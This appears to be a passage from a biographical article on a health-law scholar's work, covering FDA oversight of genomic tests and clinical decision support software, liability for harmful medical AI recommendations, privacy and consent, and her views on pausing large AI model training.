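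Courts examine such a rule more or less strictly depending on how they classify the speech. If officials restrict speech because of its content, they must normally show that they have a compelling interest and that no milder measure would serve it. The test is easier to meet for advertising and other commercial speech. Officials may ban misleading claims outright, and may restrict truthful ones if this directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Courts are more lenient still when a rule governs conduct and affects speech only incidentally, as the rules on surgery do.

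Evans put a researcher's disclosure of genetic results to a participant in the most protected class of speech because it is not advertising. Two Supreme Court decisions support her position. In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Court refused to let the government suppress truthful information about drugs for fear that people would make bad decisions. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it treated the creation and sharing of information as speech. Preventing medical harm is a compelling interest, but requiring the researcher to say that the result needs confirming would restrict speech much less than requiring silence.

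Nobody knows whether a result is true until someone has checked the test. If the laboratory swapped two samples, the participant hears a false statement about her own body. Regulators can reasonably say that they are controlling the quality of a service, and that the report is merely its product. Evans's best answer is that CLIA does not regulate the same sloppy test if the researcher never tells the participant the result. This answer works well against CLIA but less well against FDA, which reviews a device before anyone sells it, whether or not a doctor ever mentions the result.

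### FDA and laboratory-developed tests

Most genomic tests in the United States are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs on samples that doctors send in. A company that sells test kits to other laboratories needs FDA's permission. FDA long maintained that laboratory-developed tests were also medical devices, but for decades it mostly chose not to enforce the device rules against them. CLIA inspectors check whether a laboratory measures accurately, but not whether its measurements give doctors useful information about disease.

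In 2014 FDA proposed to end its restraint. Evans responded the next year in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with two physicians, Wylie Burke and Gail Jarvik, who led the University of Washington sequencing project on which Evans worked. They doubted that review before sale suits genome sequencing. The maker of a pregnancy test can show in advance what a positive result means, but a sequencer finds millions of variants in each patient, many of them so rare that no single laboratory can interpret them. Laboratories learn what these variants mean later, by comparing cases, so Evans and her coauthors wanted regulators to put more effort into collecting evidence after a test is in use. Under this approach, some early patients will make decisions based on interpretations that later prove wrong.

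*Deadly Delay* (2020), which Evans wrote with the law professor and physician Ellen Wright Clayton, is a much angrier piece. In ordinary times a hospital laboratory could have designed a test for a new virus and started using it. In early February 2020 the government declared a COVID emergency, which allowed FDA to authorise tests quickly. FDA then required laboratories to obtain this authorisation, so the emergency made it harder for them to start testing. Meanwhile, the test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had sent to public laboratories proved faulty. On 29 February, after the virus had been spreading for weeks, FDA relented and let qualified laboratories start testing while they prepared their applications.

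Evans and Clayton are right about the perverse effect, though CDC's faulty kits were also partly to blame. FDA officials also had evidence for their caution. Of the first 125 applications that laboratories submitted for COVID tests, 82 had problems with design or validation. And when FDA let companies sell antibody tests without review that March, so many bad ones appeared that it reversed the policy in May. Still, a slightly inaccurate test in February would probably have been more useful than no test. Letting laboratories start testing while FDA checked their data, as it did from the end of February, seems better than either extreme.

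FDA tried again in May 2024, with a final rule that would have brought laboratory-developed tests under the device requirements over four years. It could cite Theranos, which had given patients unreliable results from laboratory-developed blood tests. Laboratory groups sued, and on 31 March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down. He held that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service and that Congress had not given FDA authority over it. The government did not appeal, and in September 2025 FDA restored the old wording of its regulation. Laboratories remain subject to CLIA and to state rules, the strictest of which are New York's. FDA would probably need a new statute to try again, and Congress has considered such bills for years without passing one.

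### Gene editing

Evans has written less on gene editing. She attended the international summit on editing human genes in December 2015. In 2016, she compared national regulatory systems in a paper that the National Academy of Sciences commissioned, and she took part in an Oxford Union debate on gene editing.

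## Writing and public positions on medical AI

The distinction between products and services, which decided the case on laboratory-developed tests, is also central to Evans's work on medical AI. Companies make and sell software that advises doctors, but doctors rely on it for part of their reasoning, and American law has mostly left the supervision of doctors to the states and the medical profession.

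### When software is a medical device

Clinical decision support (CDS) software gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations for diagnosis or treatment. A simple program might warn a doctor that two of a patient's drugs interact badly, while a more advanced one might compare the patient with thousands of earlier patients and recommend a treatment. In 2013 FDA and foreign regulators developed the idea that a program can be a medical device in its own right, even on an ordinary phone or computer. Software companies feared broad regulation and pressed Congress to clarify the law.

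The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support (CDS) software from FDA's authority. A program is not a device if it works with medical information, makes its recommendations to a health professional, and lets that professional independently review the basis for them, so that the developer does not intend anyone to rely mainly on the program. Software that analyses medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment remains a device even if it meets these conditions. FDA treats the absence of such analysis as a separate condition, so lawyers usually count four conditions rather than three, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) does. FDA can still regulate an exempt program as a device if it finds the program likely to cause serious harm, but only through a formal procedure.

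A program that highlights suspicious areas on a mammogram is therefore a device, while one that recommends a cancer treatment from the patient's written record may not be, depending largely on whether the doctor can review the basis for its recommendation. A program that applies a published guideline can show the doctor the relevant page. A machine-learning model may use a pattern drawn from hundreds of details in earlier patients' records, and even its developers may be unable to state that pattern as a rule.

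In 2018 Evans and the law professor Pilar Ossorio published an article on the regulation of CDS software under the Act. Evans returned to the problem of independent review in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software* (2022), written with Frank Pasquale, a law professor known for his criticism of secret algorithms. They pointed out that the test depends on what the developer intends, and that FDA had not explained how it would judge intent. FDA could list technical features that make a model explainable, or have doctors use the program and ask whether they understand its advice. Its draft guidance in 2017 and 2019 did neither. If FDA treats all machine learning as unexplainable, developers gain nothing by making their models clearer. If it takes developers at their word, they can escape regulation by printing on the label that doctors should review every recommendation.

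Testing the software with doctors seems the better approach, but asking whether they understand it would not be enough, because people often think they understand a plausible explanation. FDA would learn more from a trial that included some wrong recommendations and measured how many the doctors rejected.

### A patient harmed by a wrong recommendation

Suppose a program's training data included few patients with failing kidneys. The program recommends too high a dose of a blood thinner for a woman with this condition. Her doctor follows the recommendation, and she has a brain bleed.

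A patient harmed after her doctor relied on an AI program could sue the doctor for malpractice, but she would have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, which in many states means customary practice. If the program usually does better than doctors working alone, relying on it may have been reasonable. She could sue the developer for negligence, but much of the evidence would be in code and data that the company keeps secret. The hospital might know more, but Evans and Pasquale note that developers' licences commonly shift liability to the hospital, and that contracts for electronic record systems may forbid it to disclose safety problems.

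Product liability would help the patient because she could sue the developer directly, in some cases without proving carelessness. The hospital's contract could not waive her rights. But she would first have to persuade a court that the software is a product. Courts have historically treated software as a service, according to Sidley's *Product Liability Considerations for AI-Enabled Medtech* (2024).

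Evans and Pasquale answer that FDA regulates only products. If FDA has classified a program as a medical device, a state court that called it a service would in effect be finding that FDA had exceeded its authority, and courts rarely second-guess FDA on technical matters. This is a good argument, but a judge could avoid it because "device" is a term in a federal statute and "product" is a term in state injury law. The same program could therefore be a device for FDA's purposes and a service in a lawsuit. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, courts have still been reluctant to treat standalone software as a product, particularly when it gives advice, though more plaintiffs now ask them to.

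If the court accepts that the program is a product, the woman's most natural claim is that its design was defective. For a complex product, she would usually have to show that the maker could have used a reasonable alternative design. Evans and Pasquale treat the choice of training data as part of the design. The woman would argue that the developer should have included more patients with kidney disease, and the jury would consider the cost, the delay and whether such data were available. Large shared datasets like the one Evans has worked on would make it harder for a developer to claim that the data were unavailable.

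Treating the data as part of the design also avoids the problem that courts seldom hold anyone liable for wrong information as such. In 1981, in a case over a fatal plane crash, a federal appeals court accepted that a misleading pilots' chart was a defective product. Ten years later the same court refused to hold a publisher liable for a dangerously inaccurate mushroom guide, which it compared to a book on how to use a compass, whereas the chart was like the compass itself. CDS software looks more like the chart, because doctors use it as a working tool.

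Evans and Pasquale also suggest a more inventive claim, that the program has a manufacturing defect. A product has this kind of defect if it departs from its maker's design, however careful the maker was. If the developer said that doctors could review the program's reasoning, the woman's lawyer could call her doctor as a witness and ask the doctor to explain the recommended dose. If the doctor could not, the program would not be what its developer said it was. A developer's promise of explainability, made to avoid FDA oversight, would then be evidence against the developer.

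This claim would be most useful against software that FDA does not regulate, but there the woman cannot rely on FDA regulation to show that the software is a product. Evans and Pasquale recognise that the developer of such software would call it a service. The woman could reply that an unexplainable program was a device all along, but under the Act the developer's intention matters, and an honest developer may have tried to make its program explainable and failed. She would also have to prove that a proper explanation would have led her doctor to notice the mistake.

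She might also claim that the developer failed to warn doctors about patients like her. That claim would be stronger if the company had known of the problem and said nothing.

Whether the woman can sue also depends on how the program reached the market. Bloomberg Law reports that federal law generally blocks state injury suits over devices that have gone through premarket approval, FDA's most rigorous review. The Supreme Court established this in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed suits over a device cleared through the less demanding 510(k) route. Most medical AI takes that route, so she could probably sue. She would be worse off if the program had gone through premarket approval, because federal law might block her claim, or if FDA had never regulated it, because she might not have a product to sue over.

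Evans and Pasquale want lawsuits to supplement an FDA that they consider overburdened. In 2006, however, Evans wanted insurance to replace lawsuits over drug injuries, partly because few injured patients sued. That problem is probably worse with software, since patients may not know that their doctor used any. Lawsuits might still push developers to improve their training data, but many patients like the woman in the example would get nothing.

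### Medical software and doctors' speech

FDA issued its final CDS guidance in September 2022 and read the Act's exemption narrowly. Under the guidance, a program that gave a single diagnosis instead of a list of options, or that warned of an emergency such as sepsis, would generally be a device. FDA worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough thought, especially under time pressure.

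In July 2023 Evans filed a citizen petition asking FDA to withdraw its guidance on clinical decision support (CDS) software. According to FDAnews' *Petitioner Says FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance Violates First Amendment*, she wrote as a private citizen and as a patient who wanted her doctors to be able to use insights from CDS tools. FDA describes the guidance as non-binding and addresses it to developers, but Evans argued that in practice it restricts the information doctors can use to advise patients. An industry group, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, had filed a similar petition that February through Epstein Becker & Green, where Evans had once practised. That petition relied on the states' constitutional power over medical practice, an argument that, as Evans notes, courts have not accepted.

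In *FDA Regulation of Physicians' Professional Speech* (2024), Evans makes her full argument for a doctor's right to receive information. Ten years earlier, she had defended a researcher's right to tell people their genetic results. She leaves aside whether software companies or AI systems have speech rights. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion tell patients about state-funded abortions. The Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection. Evans reasons that if a doctor's advice is protected speech, the government also needs a strong justification for controlling what the doctor may consult before giving it. Doctors constantly have to judge weak evidence, and she cites reviews that found high-quality evidence behind only 10–18% of health care decisions.

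Evans thinks Congress was right to limit FDA's role to programs whose reasoning doctors can't check. When doctors can check the reasoning, a program helps them do what they have always done in their heads, and the profession can supervise its use. She objects that FDA changed that limit by giving ordinary words in the Act, such as "recommendations", special narrow meanings. She also objects that FDA let developers satisfy the requirement of independent review through labelling and disclosure, instead of finding out whether doctors understood the software. If FDA thought a type of program dangerous, she argues, it should have used the formal procedure in the Act.

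Her concern grew because a recent change in the law had given FDA more power over medical practice. She describes the change in an account reprinted in a *Journal of Free Speech Law* post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. In 2021 a federal court held that FDA could ban a device entirely but could not ban just one of its uses. FDA asked Congress to reverse this, and Congress did so in December 2022, deep in a 1,653-page spending bill. Evans argues that Congress could not expand FDA's power over CDS software in the same way, because the First Amendment binds Congress too.

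FDA has a good case on safety. A blood analyser also supplies information for a doctor's advice, and few people would say that the First Amendment stops FDA from checking whether it works. Evans would treat CDS software differently because a doctor can review its reasoning. Such review works for a program that applies a guideline, but a doctor who reads a sensible explanation for one patient can't tell that a model is wrong twice as often for one group of patients. Someone has to compare the model's results across thousands of patients, and a regulator can require this before the software goes on sale. State medical boards can discipline careless doctors but don't license software companies.

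The precedent also fits imperfectly. As Evans acknowledges, the California law forced clinics to deliver a message, while her complaint is that FDA stops doctors from learning and saying what they want. Her narrower argument, that FDA departed from the Act, is stronger and does not depend on the Constitution. Senator Bill Cassidy made the same argument in April 2024, according to Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*. Two months later the Supreme Court told federal courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which would have helped anyone who challenged the guidance on that ground.

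According to Medmarc's *FDA Encountering Strong Opposition to CDS Final Guidance*, FDA had until January 2024 to give Evans an initial reply. The agency does not appear to have decided her petition. The lawyer who filed the February petition studied how long FDA takes to answer such requests and wrote on an Epstein Becker Green blog that the data suggested "I may well die before I hear back".

On 6 January 2026 FDA replaced the guidance anyway. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that FDA had not asked for public comment first. They noted that the new text does not specifically mention AI, although FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), an important change is that FDA will ease enforcement for certain software that recommends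 a single diagnosis or treatment. Medmarc, an insurer, called the rewrite a significant relaxation, while Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), saw no fundamental shift toward deregulation.

The change may be large for a developer whose program gives one answer, but it does not settle Evans's objection, because FDA can ease enforcement without conceding that it lacks authority. It took the same approach to laboratory-developed tests for decades and then tried to regulate them.

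### Privacy and fairness

In October 2022 the White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of principles for automated systems in every field. Evans criticised this kind of general rule in *Rules for Robots, and Why Medical AI Breaks Them* (2023). Her main example is consent. A rule that people should control the use of their data seems right for advertising, but it can make medical AI less fair. If some groups refuse more often than others, developers will train their models on unrepresentative records, and the models may give worse advice to patients from those groups. Evans prefers an older tradition in medical privacy, in which doctors and others who hold patients' data owe them duties of care and confidentiality even without a signed agreement. She also discussed the conflict between individual control and fairness in *The HIPAA Privacy Rule at Age 25* (2023),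 which is about privacy rules that would support fairer AI.

This extends her earlier point about consent bias, with higher stakes because the bias can now affect treatment. But representative records do not guarantee a fair model. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), whom Evans and Pasquale cite, studied a program widely used to choose patients for extra care. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because its developers had used past spending as a measure of illness, and the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this error. Some of the people most likely to refuse consent also have good reasons to distrust medicine, and using their records anyway may confirm their distrust.

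In *Co-creating Consent for Data Use* (2024), Evans and her Florida colleague Azra Bihorac look for a way to give such people a say. They argue that the consent form of the 1970s cannot protect privacy when researchers use data on a huge scale. They propose using AI to gather the views of very many people on how others should use their data, and to help human regulators keep up. But this would still leave out people who never answer, and someone would have to check that the AI reported the others' views accurately.

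Evans's CV lists another article, *Reconceiving Safety Regulation for AI/ML Medical Software*, with Bihorac and Eric Rosenthal, the head of CHoRUS, for publication in 2026. At the journal's symposium in February 2025, she spoke about software developers and the "corporate practice of medicine" doctrine, under which many states forbid companies to practise medicine. If a program's advice amounts to practising medicine, states might use that doctrine against its developer without waiting for FDA to act.

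### The proposed pause on large AI models

Evans has said less about AI outside medicine. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. That June, she gave her opinion of the proposal in *Weighing the great AI pause*, a University of Florida interview with three of the university's professors.

She called a moratorium the most extreme form of precaution, one that makes sense only if the risks are very serious and people can learn how to handle them while it lasts. She doubted that they could, because many of the risks were unknown and researchers would discover them only by continuing to work. Six months was also too short, because Congress can take five years or more to pass a law creating a new regulatory system, and the regulations can take another five to seven. Responsible developers might also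 stop while others carried on.

Evans preferred licensed research, which she thought safer than presuming a technology harmless until it hurts someone. In medicine and environmental regulation, government agencies permit risky work if researchers accept safety and ethical oversight and follow a protocol designed to reveal the risks. She also wanted separate rules for each use of AI, since a robotic vacuum cleaner needs less oversight than software that makes life-and-death recommendations in a hospital.

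She compared the proposal with earlier calls for moratoria on recombinant DNA and gene editing, but the DNA case partly supports a pause. Scientists halted some experiments in 1974, agreed on precautions at Asilomar, California, the next year, and had NIH guidelines by 1976, without waiting for Congress. This was easier because there were few laboratories and NIH funded many of them. Regulating each use separately also leaves a gap with large models, because the same model can draft a letter, suggest a diagnosis or help someone break into a computer. Her licences could fill that gap if they covered model training.

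These were her views three months after GPT-4 came out. Most of the AI talks she has listed since then are about medicine. In September 2025 she joined a panel on whether regulators should define norms for how AI behaves in clinical care.
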